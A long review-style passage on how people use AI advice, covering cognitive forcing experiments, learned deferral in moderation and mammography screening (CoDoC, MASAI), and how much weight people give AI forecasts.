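Overall accuracy stayed the same because people also seem to have rejected more good advice. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for right advice, but it follows from the table. If *A* is the share of people with ordinary explanations who found the right ingredient when the AI was right, then

0.75 × *A* + 0.25 × 8 = 56,

which makes *A* 72%. The same calculation gives 67% with forcing and about 40% without AI. In the earlier notation, ordinary explanations had a gain (*g*) of 32 points when the AI was right and a loss (*h*) of 41 when it was wrong. Forcing had a gain of 27 and a loss of 22. It therefore made the routine-failure trade-off less steep, as a lower degree of automation should, although the AI did exactly the same work.

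Compared with people given ordinary explanations, people given cognitive forcing did 5 points worse when the AI's advice was right and 19 points better when it was wrong. The loss and gain cancel out when the AI is right 19 / (5 + 19), or about 79%, of the time. If a decision counts as correct only when both choices are correct, the gain is 6 points and the loss about 4.7, so the break-even point falls to about 56%. These estimates come from rounded averages and small differences, and they assume that people would behave the same way with a better or worse AI. Still, they suggest that forcing people to think on every case does more harm than good when the AI is right 95% of the time, unless its rare errors are especially serious.

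### Who benefits, and how

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a trait describing how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the main source of carbohydrate. The success rate rose from 8% to 29% in the group that enjoyed thinking more and from 9% to 26% in the other group. The rate of getting the complete decision right rose from 2% to 11% in the first group, but the second group's rise, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

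The researchers concluded that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think and could widen the gap between them and others. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because a significant improvement in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the two improvements differ. People who enjoy thinking also overrelied on the AI more to begin with, so they had more room to improve. With ordinary explanations, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, who more often made a different mistake.

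The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, but they may have worked in different ways. In the on-demand design, someone who never clicks the button can't follow bad advice, however little they think. A later experiment with the same kind of button suggests this matters. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) had people choose exercises for fictional clients. When advice was available on demand, people high in need for cognition opened it 52% of the time, and people low in it 21% of the time. The button probably let many in the second group work without AI more than it prompted them to think.

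The 2026 experiments also complicate the theory behind forcing, which is that people follow wrong advice because they don't engage with it. In the larger experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations without recommendations than from recommendations with explanations, which suggests that they engaged more. But they also overrelied more, so people may be misled by an explanation even when they think about it.

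### Later tests

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tests a milder kind of forcing, which leaves out part of the AI's explanation so that people would have to work out the rest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that approaches like this have reduced overreliance.

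Language models have made advice harder to judge, because people now have to assess long drafts and multi-step plans as well as single answers. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

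One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. Accepting work that contained an error counted as overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest among people who answered the question about assumptions and highest among those who answered the what-if question. That difference was statistically significant, but no forcing group differed significantly from the control group after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper's summary says that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

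A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict the first. It puts the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback at less than half the control group's. But it also reverses the order of all the groups and makes tasks with errors look easier than those without, when the raw results show the opposite. Most likely, the statistical model predicted inaccurate feedback and the paper mislabelled the outcome as accurate feedback. If so, the adjusted analysis favours the assumptions question over no forcing, though without a correction for multiple comparisons. Someone would need to repeat the experiment to settle the question's effect.

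The assumptions question may also have helped by giving people information. It came with possible answers that GPT-4o had written about each step, and reading a plausible assumption could point people to a flaw in the plan. The what-if question used a fixed template and gave no such hints.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found no clear benefit from prompting people to reflect. Their 108 participants each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of extra support. Neither asking people for their own feedback nor having the AI ask questions about its suggestion significantly improved accuracy. With only 18 people per group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

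Its first two steps are more informative, because all 108 people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 correct answers they had reached alone, or 46%. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, or 42%. They were about as likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one as the reverse, so working out an answer first did not help them tell good advice from bad.

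For practising doctors using AI, the closest evidence comes from the answer-first experiments, which conflict on whether diagnosing first helps.

### Lost time

The practical objection to cognitive forcing is that it takes time, as reflected in the title of *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of how ophthalmologists view measures against anchoring on AI advice. Over 100 meals, the 30-second wait in the founding experiment would add up to 50 minutes. If the wait worked as well as the average forcing design, people would correctly identify about one more ingredient but make about two fewer fully correct decisions. In the alien-medicine puzzles, where people answered first, the delay was shorter, but under time pressure it still reduced how many puzzles they could finish.

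Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest using forcing only on the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Their figures for finding the main source of carbohydrate show why this could work. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of one half of its cases and 55% of the other, and can tell which half a case belongs to. Compared with ordinary explanations, forcing would lower accuracy by about 3.8 points in the first half and raise it by about 5.8 in the second. Using it on every case would raise overall accuracy by about 1 point, while using it only in the second half would raise overall accuracy by about 2.9 points and take half the extra time.

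The example is invented. With selective forcing, people might learn that a delay means the AI is unsure, and check less when there is no delay.

The 2026 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of this reply. A program learned from earlier participants when to show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer advice on demand or offer nothing. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those whose help followed the program's most accurate policy did better than those who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In each experiment, one half of the participants also achieved complementary performance, meaning that they did better than both the AI alone and people alone. In the first experiment, this half was the people high in need for cognition, who got 75% correct, compared with 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people alone.

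But the researchers had given the program information about whether the AI was right on each question, a simplification they acknowledge is unrealistic. The program mostly showed recommendations when they were right and withheld them or made them optional when they were wrong. Each question had only two options, so when the AI was wrong, the program could have used the same information to recommend the other option. The experiments show how much people could gain from perfectly timed help, but a real system would have to rely on its own confidence estimates, which are sometimes wrong.

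### Dislike and habituation

People may also refuse to use a system that makes them work. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca said that participants disliked the interventions, but the ratings in the 2021 paper are milder. On a five-point scale, people were slightly less inclined to use the forcing designs often than the ordinary ones (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91), but neither difference was statistically significant. They found the forcing designs more complex, though not more difficult, and preferred them to having no AI. Only people high in need for cognition, who had gained the most, trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

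Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But someone who distrusts an AI will follow less of its advice, good or bad, under any design, so the correlation doesn't show that a design has to be unpopular to work.

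Ratings are a poor guide to effectiveness. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but they missed more errors with the what-if question. The doctors in O'Sullivan and Schofield's trial believed in a tool that had not improved their diagnoses. Still, how much people like a system affects whether they keep using it. In the same Communications of the ACM article, Riva argues that professionals in healthcare or law may accept some friction, while consumers usually abandon products that demand mental effort.

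Habituation could be a bigger problem, because it would affect people who have no choice about using the system. A radiologist who has to type a first impression before every AI reading could soon type "normal" without looking. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites work by Vance and colleagues (2018) on how people tune out computer security warnings over time. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, mentions findings that forcing can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians.

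The forcing experiments are too short to show whether the benefit lasts. The 2021 experiment took an average of 15 minutes and the writing tasks about an hour. Advice was also wrong on at least a quarter of the meals and in three of the five writing tasks, so people often had errors to find. Errors are usually rarer at work, so people would have less reason to make the effort, and they can wait or type as the design requires without thinking about the advice. To find out whether the benefit lasts, researchers would have to follow people for weeks, at a realistic error rate, and compare how many errors they catch at the start and at the end.

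### What a successful interruption shows

Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, raises a different doubt, about when results like these are informative. If interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, they weren't trying very hard, and the experiment has mostly measured inattention. Hullman thinks the harder problems are those where people reason deliberately but from mistaken beliefs, which a pause won't fix. For example, radiologists who can't recognise a rare tumour still won't recognise it after a 30-second pause.

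One commenter replies that interrupting people is harder than it sounds, because people spend much of the day acting without deliberate thought and seldom interrupt themselves. Hullman replies that a simple interruption is most useful as a baseline. Researchers can use it to estimate how much people improve just by paying attention, then test whether a more elaborate explanation or display adds anything.

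By that standard, the wait in the founding experiment is the most informative of the three designs, because people only had to wait. Waiting was not detectably worse than answering first, so attention alone may explain much of the benefit. The writing experiment suggests that what people do during the interruption, or what the question tells them, also matters. Both of its questions interrupted people, but those who considered assumptions caught significantly more errors than those who imagined a step failing. The experiment had no group that simply waited for as long as the others spent on their questions, so it can't show whether either question was better than a pause.

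## Dividing cases between the AI and people

In nearly every design so far, a person decides every case. A system can instead let the AI decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people. Human-factors researchers study a similar arrangement called adaptive automation, in which the degree of automation changes with the situation. For example, an air traffic control system might watch for possible collisions when traffic is heavy and hand the job back to the controller when traffic is light. The aim is to give people help when they need it while keeping them practised at the task.

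Machine-learning systems can change the degree of automation from one case to the next. A moderation system might remove an obvious threat on its own but send a sarcastic joke to a moderator. The choice usually depends on how likely the model is to be right, not on the moderator's workload, so these systems are designed to improve accuracy and save time rather than to keep people in practice.

In conditional delegation, people write the rules for which cases the AI may handle, while in learned deferral, a program learns from past cases which ones to pass to a person.

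### Rules that moderators write in advance

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 online workers write keyword rules for a model that detects toxic comments. Each rule named a word, and the system reported only comments that contained the word and that the model classified as toxic. A control group wrote the kind of rules Reddit moderators already use, which don't involve a model and report every comment containing the word.

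Participants could search for a word and read comments that contained it. Those writing rules for the model also saw how it classified each comment. Some also saw highlights on the words that led to each classification, and others saw the highlights plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. Everyone had to write at least ten rules. They earned a bonus that increased with the number of toxic comments their rules reported and decreased with the number of harmless ones.

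Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments like those the model was trained on. The other half worked with Reddit comments, on which the model was much less reliable. Even when the researchers set it to report only comments it classified as toxic with high confidence, just 58% of the Reddit comments it reported were toxic.

That percentage is the model's precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. On both sites, people's rules made the model significantly more precise than when it worked on every comment. On Wikipedia, the model alone was more precise than keyword rules without a model, so delegation did better than either and achieved complementary performance. On Reddit, delegation was no better than the keyword rules.

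Precision doesn't count the toxic comments that nobody reports. Delegation rules can only remove some of the model's reports, so they never catch a toxic comment that the model misses. Suppose a model reports 1,000 comments, of which 700 are toxic. If the rules keep 400 of those reports, and 340 of them are toxic, precision rises from 70% to 85%, but 360 toxic comments that the model found go unreported. Lai and colleagues accept this loss because volunteer moderators don't have time to deal with every toxic comment. The loss is easier to accept for insults than for threats of violence. A platform could also raise precision by having the model report only the comments it is most confident are toxic, so the fairest test would compare people's rules with a stricter model that makes the same number of reports.

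Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the rules. People wrote rules faster with the list of common words than with verdicts alone, apparently because they copied words from it. On Reddit, however, people who saw the list wrote rules that were significantly less precise as a set than those of people who saw only verdicts. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common but unreliable words, such as a swear word that Reddit users often include in harmless comments. That example doesn't explain the difference, because the same share of participants, 58.6%, chose that word in both groups.

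Conditional delegation also changes the form overreliance takes. A moderator who writes a bad rule wrongly trusts the model on every comment that matches it, rather than on a single comment.

### The rule for passing a case to a person

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learned deferral in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to jointly train a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the person should handle the case.

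The best rule for the rejector follows from a short argument. For a case with features *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the model's chance of being right and *e*(*x*) the person's. If the AI decides the case, the expected accuracy is *m*(*x*), and if the person decides it, the expected accuracy is *e*(*x*). As long as assigning one case doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy is highest when each case goes to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. The system should therefore pass a case to the person when

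*e*(*x*) > *m*(*x*).

If the person's time is worth *t* points of accuracy per case, the condition becomes *e*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) > *t*. Sheridan and Parasuraman earlier compared person and machine in a similar way, but for a type of failure rather than for each case.

Suppose, for example, that a moderation system receives equal numbers of three kinds of post:

| Post | Model's chance of being right | Moderator's chance of being right | Who should decide |
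|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 97% | 92% | AI |
| Sarcastic joke between friends | 60% | 85% | Moderator |
| Slang that few people know | 55% | 50% | AI |

The model alone would be right 70.7% of the time and the moderator alone 75.7%. Dividing the posts between them by the rule raises this to 79%. A simpler system that sent the moderator every post on which the model was less than 70% sure would be right 77.3% of the time, because it would also send the slang posts. The model's uncertainty is not enough reason to involve a person, because the person may be even less likely to be right.

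In practice, a system has to estimate these chances from past cases. Training it to minimise the number of errors directly is difficult, so researchers have it minimise a smoother measure instead. Mozannar and Sontag's measure is "consistent", meaning that minimising it leads to the best division of cases, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Among newer papers, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with changing groups of experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) deals with giving advice to the expert who receives a case.

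Better estimates of the model's uncertainty can save people a lot of work. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two deferral systems that looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines precision with the share of real cases found. The system that took account of uncertainty deferred 36% of patients to a human, compared with 69% for the one that didn't.

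### When the person's accuracy depends on the cases they get

The argument for the rule assumes that the moderator judges sarcastic jokes equally well whatever else is in the queue. But the 85% in the table dates from when the moderator saw all three kinds of post. After the change, the queue contains only jokes that are difficult for the model. The moderator might assume that anything the system passes on is suspicious and remove too much, or might get tired because there are no easy posts.

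Suppose the moderator's accuracy on the jokes drops from 85% to 58%. The system's overall accuracy is then (97 + 58 + 55)/3, or 70%. This is slightly worse than the model alone, and the platform is still paying the moderator.

Retraining the system on the new figures doesn't solve the problem. The AI is now more accurate than the moderator on all three kinds of post, so the rule assigns it every post, and accuracy is 70.7%, compared with 75.7% when the moderator judged everything. The rule can't account for this because it treats the moderator's accuracy on each post as fixed. That accuracy could also rise when the moderator has fewer posts, since there is more time for each.

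Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that earlier work on learned deferral leaves out how people's beliefs and effort respond to the cases they receive. This objection also applies to most of the medical evidence, because researchers have usually tested deferral on doctors' past decisions.

### Deferral in simulated cancer screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a deferral system that works with an existing diagnostic model. CoDoC learns when to defer from past cases, and for each case it needs only the model's confidence score, a doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate the scores at which the model is more likely than the doctor to be right. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing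 reliable AI tools for healthcare* that the AI decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and doctors decide the cases in between.

The largest test used old mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared | Human readings per woman |
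|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the usual two | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to the usual two radiologists, it found about as many cancers as ordinary double reading and needed only a third as many readings. The AI must therefore have decided roughly two thirds of the cases alone, clearing some women and calling others back for more tests. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading, but the rates in the table imply a reduction of about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

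The paper also describes the version with one radiologist as more accurate than double reading, but this claim is harder to accept. That version cleared slightly more healthy women but found 64.4% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The researchers' statistical test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points before counting a system as worse.

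Deferral helps only if doctors are better than the AI on some identifiable group of cases. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of them but did not improve the two most accurate. For those two, even the best possible deferral rule, chosen using the test answers, barely improved on the AI alone. Handing cases to a radiologist would have helped in almost no range of confidence scores.

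*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares having the AI or the physician go first when diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome, a serious lung condition, from chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI went first and deferred to a physician if unsure, and 82.4% when the physician went first and deferred to the AI. The AI alone reached 84.7% and physicians alone 80.8%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. When the AI went first, it could decide up to 79% of cases without a physician.

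CoDoC has not had a similar test in a working clinic. The simulations reused opinions that radiologists had given during ordinary screening, when most mammograms were normal. Under CoDoC, radiologists would mainly see mammograms that were difficult for the AI, and they would know this. They might look more carefully or call back more healthy women, and it is impossible to tell which from old records.

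### The MASAI screening trial

The MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work on real patients in Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

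The AI therefore decided on its own only whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram, not whether to clear a woman or call her back. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this cut the number of readings by 44%. If each woman usually gets two readings, the average fell to about 1.1, so only around one woman in eight got a second reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

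| Measure | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial still met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. False positives did not rise, and radiologists found 29% more cancers at screening.

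The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer (82 compared with 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found by ordinary screening in a later round, or would never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one round earlier can still help a patient, but the trial doesn't yet show how many benefited.

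MASAI is the strongest evidence in this area because it measured what happened to patients when radiologists worked with the system. But radiologists in the AI group had fewer mammograms to read and also saw the AI's risk scores and marks, so the trial can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the advice. It also compared whole screening programmes, so the results don't show how often a radiologist missed a cancer because the AI had given it a low score.

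### Testing different mixes of automation and advice

Agarwal and colleagues separated those effects in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

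In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. For every probability *x*, the researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the share of judgments that people got right after seeing it. The AI alone would answer "true" when *x* was above 50% and "false" when it was below, so it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide a case alone when

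max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

This is the same deferral rule, but it uses the accuracy of people who have seen the AI's output. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, its prediction was no better than a guess, but people were right 62% of the time. When the AI's probability was below about 33% or above about 69%, people did worse than they would have by following it, so the best policy was to let the AI decide.

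The approach assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on which other cases they receive or how the system chose them. Under that assumption, *V* can predict the results of untested arrangements. The researchers tested its predictions in a second stage, where about 2,000 new participants judged statements under five arrangements. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI working alone, and counts statements that the AI decided as taking people no time.

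| Arrangement | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
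| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The predictions were all within about 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best arrangement combined automation and advice, but nearly all of the benefit came from automation. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. This makes sense, since a probability near 50% tells people very little. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about had also worked in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Here it mostly removed people's problem with using advice, because they no longer judged the cases where advice was most informative.

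Advice was more useful when people had to decide every case. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and a signal with three levels did as well as an exact probability. A platform that wants people to make every decision may therefore lose little by replacing exact scores with "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", although participants saw three numbers, not those words.

People erred more by trusting their own judgment too much than by ignoring the AI. When they reported being certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's slight tendency to underweight the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. They mention an earlier study in which radiologists judged their own abilities fairly well but gave too little weight to the AI. Training people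 to trust an AI more might therefore help radiologists but do little for lay fact-checkers.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. This is consistent with people checking less when an AI seems reliable, but the researchers estimate that the reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of people's own information.

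The experiment gives limited support to the objection that deferral changes people's accuracy. On statements the AI rated as probably false, people were right 61% of the time without help and 73% of the time when they saw the AI's low probability. A system that relied on the first figure would have underestimated the accuracy of people who receive advice. The change came from the advice, not from the mix of cases. People's accuracy on uncertain statements was about 64% when these were mixed with others, and about the same when people received only uncertain ones. Each person judged only eight statements under each arrangement, so fatigue or new habits had little time to develop.

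### Advised people compared with the better party alone

In the second stage, people who saw the AI's probability on every statement were right 72.3% of the time, one percentage point less than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, suggests that this is common. It compared people working with an AI to whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination was worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

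The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content had better results. Combining people and AI tended to improve on both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when it was more accurate. This fits the experiments in which people answered before seeing advice and then rejected much of the correct advice they received. It also fits the hybrid confirmation tree, which did no better than the AI alone.

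AI advice can be useful even when a person and an AI together are less accurate than the better of the two alone. In the fact-checking experiment, people with AI advice were still more accurate than people without it. Matching the better of the two is also a demanding standard, because an organisation has to know in advance whether its staff or its AI will be more accurate. But if it knows that the AI is more accurate on a recognisable group of cases, having a person approve each of those cases can make the results worse.

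Agarwal and colleagues used their first-stage results to predict how accurate people would be with advice from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if they responded to its probabilities in the same way. With web access, the model alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of statements. People who saw its probabilities on every statement would be right on a predicted 83.0%, widening the gap to 3.4 points. The best mix would leave 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would be right on 86.7%, only 0.3 points more than the AI alone.

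The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 supposed errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the dataset. The prediction is also based on how lay people responded to a much weaker model in 2024. Professionals with information that the AI lacks could contribute more than they did.

When the AI decides a case alone, there is also no one to catch its mistakes. A rough calculation from the figures for GPT-4o suggests that it was wrong on about 15% of the statements it decided alone, or about eight in every 100 statements overall. People who saw the AI's probability would have corrected some of those errors but introduced more by rejecting correct answers, so automation is the better choice for ordinary facts. When a few errors are much worse than the rest, such as a missed cancer or an ignored threat of violence, a designer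 could use the same rule but weight errors by the harm they do. A case would then go to a person whenever that person would prevent more harm than their own mistakes would cause.

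## Forecasts and numerical estimates

A moderator who is advised that a post breaks a rule can only follow or reject that advice. A manager who expects to sell 100 units next month and then sees an AI forecast of 140 can settle on 110, 125 or any other number. Someone who moves a quarter of the way towards the advice takes on only part of its error if it is bad and gets only part of its benefit if it is good.

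It is also harder to say when the AI has failed. If sales turn out to be 130, the AI was off by 10, which is poor only if the manager would have come closer alone. A probability is hard to judge from a single case, since a dry day doesn't prove that a 70% chance of rain was wrong. Researchers therefore measure the average size of errors and have to choose which forecasts to treat as failures.

### Weight of advice

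The usual measure of how much people use a number is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

If a manager changes a forecast from 100 to 110 after seeing the AI's forecast of 140, the weight on the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 1 means adopting it, and 0.5 means averaging the two forecasts. The measure is undefined when the manager's first forecast equals the advice, and erratic when they are close. For example, if the AI forecasts 101 and the manager moves from 100 to 103, the weight is 3.

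A high weight isn't necessarily overreliance. Let *p* be the person's typical error and *a* the AI's (each the square root of the average squared error), and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If neither forecasts too high or too low on average, a final forecast that gives the AI a weight of *w* has an average squared error of

(1 − *w*)²*p*² + *w*²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*pa*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

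*w* = (*p*² − ρ*pa*) / (*p*² + *a*² − 2ρ*pa*).

When two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half, whatever the correlation between their errors, but averaging helps less as that correlation rises. If each forecast has a typical error of 20, their average has a typical error of 14.1 when the errors are uncorrelated and 19.0 when the correlation is 0.8.

Now suppose the AI's typical error is 10 and the person's is 20. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 0.8, and the combined forecast has a typical error of 8.9, slightly better than the AI alone. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 1, so the person should adopt the AI's forecast. In general, keeping some weight on one's own forecast helps only if the correlation ρ is less than *a*/*p*, the ratio of the AI's typical error to the person's. The correlation is often high in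 forecasting, because events such as coups and market crashes cause errors in both human and AI forecasts.

### How much weight people give an AI

In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to a company's AI, 0.55 to a personal AI and 0.55 to a human expert. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the order is uncertain. When people saw both AIs' forecasts, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own forecasts.

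*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) estimated a much lower weight, about 0.14. Volunteers forecast quantities such as exchange rates for about seven months. One group saw a chart of past values, and another saw the same chart with a forecast from a standard statistical model. The second group gave no forecasts before seeing the model's, so the researchers used the first group's forecasts to estimate what the second would have predicted without it. The low weight was partly sensible, because the model did worse than people on some questions. Skilled forecasters gave the model more weight than the rest did, and only they clearly relied on it more where it was more accurate.

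An AI can also shift a numerical judgment without supplying a number. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether "over" or "under" was more likely and could revise their estimates. These moved towards the prediction by only 7 percentage points on average, and moved most when it contradicted a firm view.

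Bayes' rule implies the reverse, that advice should move undecided people more than people who are already fairly sure. If the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, its advice should move an undecided person from 50% to 80%, but someone at 5% only to about 17%. Bad advice may therefore change people's firm answers more than it should. However, if people had been too sure to begin with, a large revision was reasonable.

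### Mistakes that people could have noticed

The best-known experiments on numerical advice used a simple model of apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four of them with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated a dollar amount, whereas those in the house-price experiment on hypothesis-driven aiding chose a price category. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each New York apartment. Some also saw the model's predicted price, and some of those saw the formula used to calculate it, which added $350,000 for every bathroom.

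On ordinary apartments, people with the model were more accurate than people without it, though they would have done better still by copying its estimates. On a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people with the model did worse than people without it, and those who saw the formula did worst. This is the routine-failure trade-off in a numerical task, with an unaided group for comparison. The result held in a repeat of the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

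The formula should have helped people notice the problem, since it showed the value of an extra bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the added detail distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, a message told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Their estimates moved further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference. To give such a warning, a real system would have to recognise unusual cases by itself.

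In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they knew there was a model. Seeing the formula did no detectable harm there either. This is encouraging for human-first protocols, although no group saw the model first for comparison. The weight of advice was also about the same for a two-feature model with a visible formula and an eight-feature model with a hidden one.

### The right to adjust a forecast

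*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared full delegation with the right to make changes. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used nine facts about each of a set of American pupils to predict how the pupil had ranked in a maths test, from 0 to 100. They chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 points on average. One group had to accept the chosen estimate as final, while the other could adjust it.

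People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when the estimate was final, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it, but the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 points. The extra uptake couldn't offset this loss because the researchers had made the algorithm and the alternative almost equally accurate. If the same pattern held elsewhere, moving 7 in every 100 choices to the algorithm would offset a loss of 0.6 points per prediction only if the alternative were about 9 points less accurate (0.6/0.07).

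People also failed to catch the worst estimates. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 points and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller adjustments to the bad ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people did not act as an "emergency brake".

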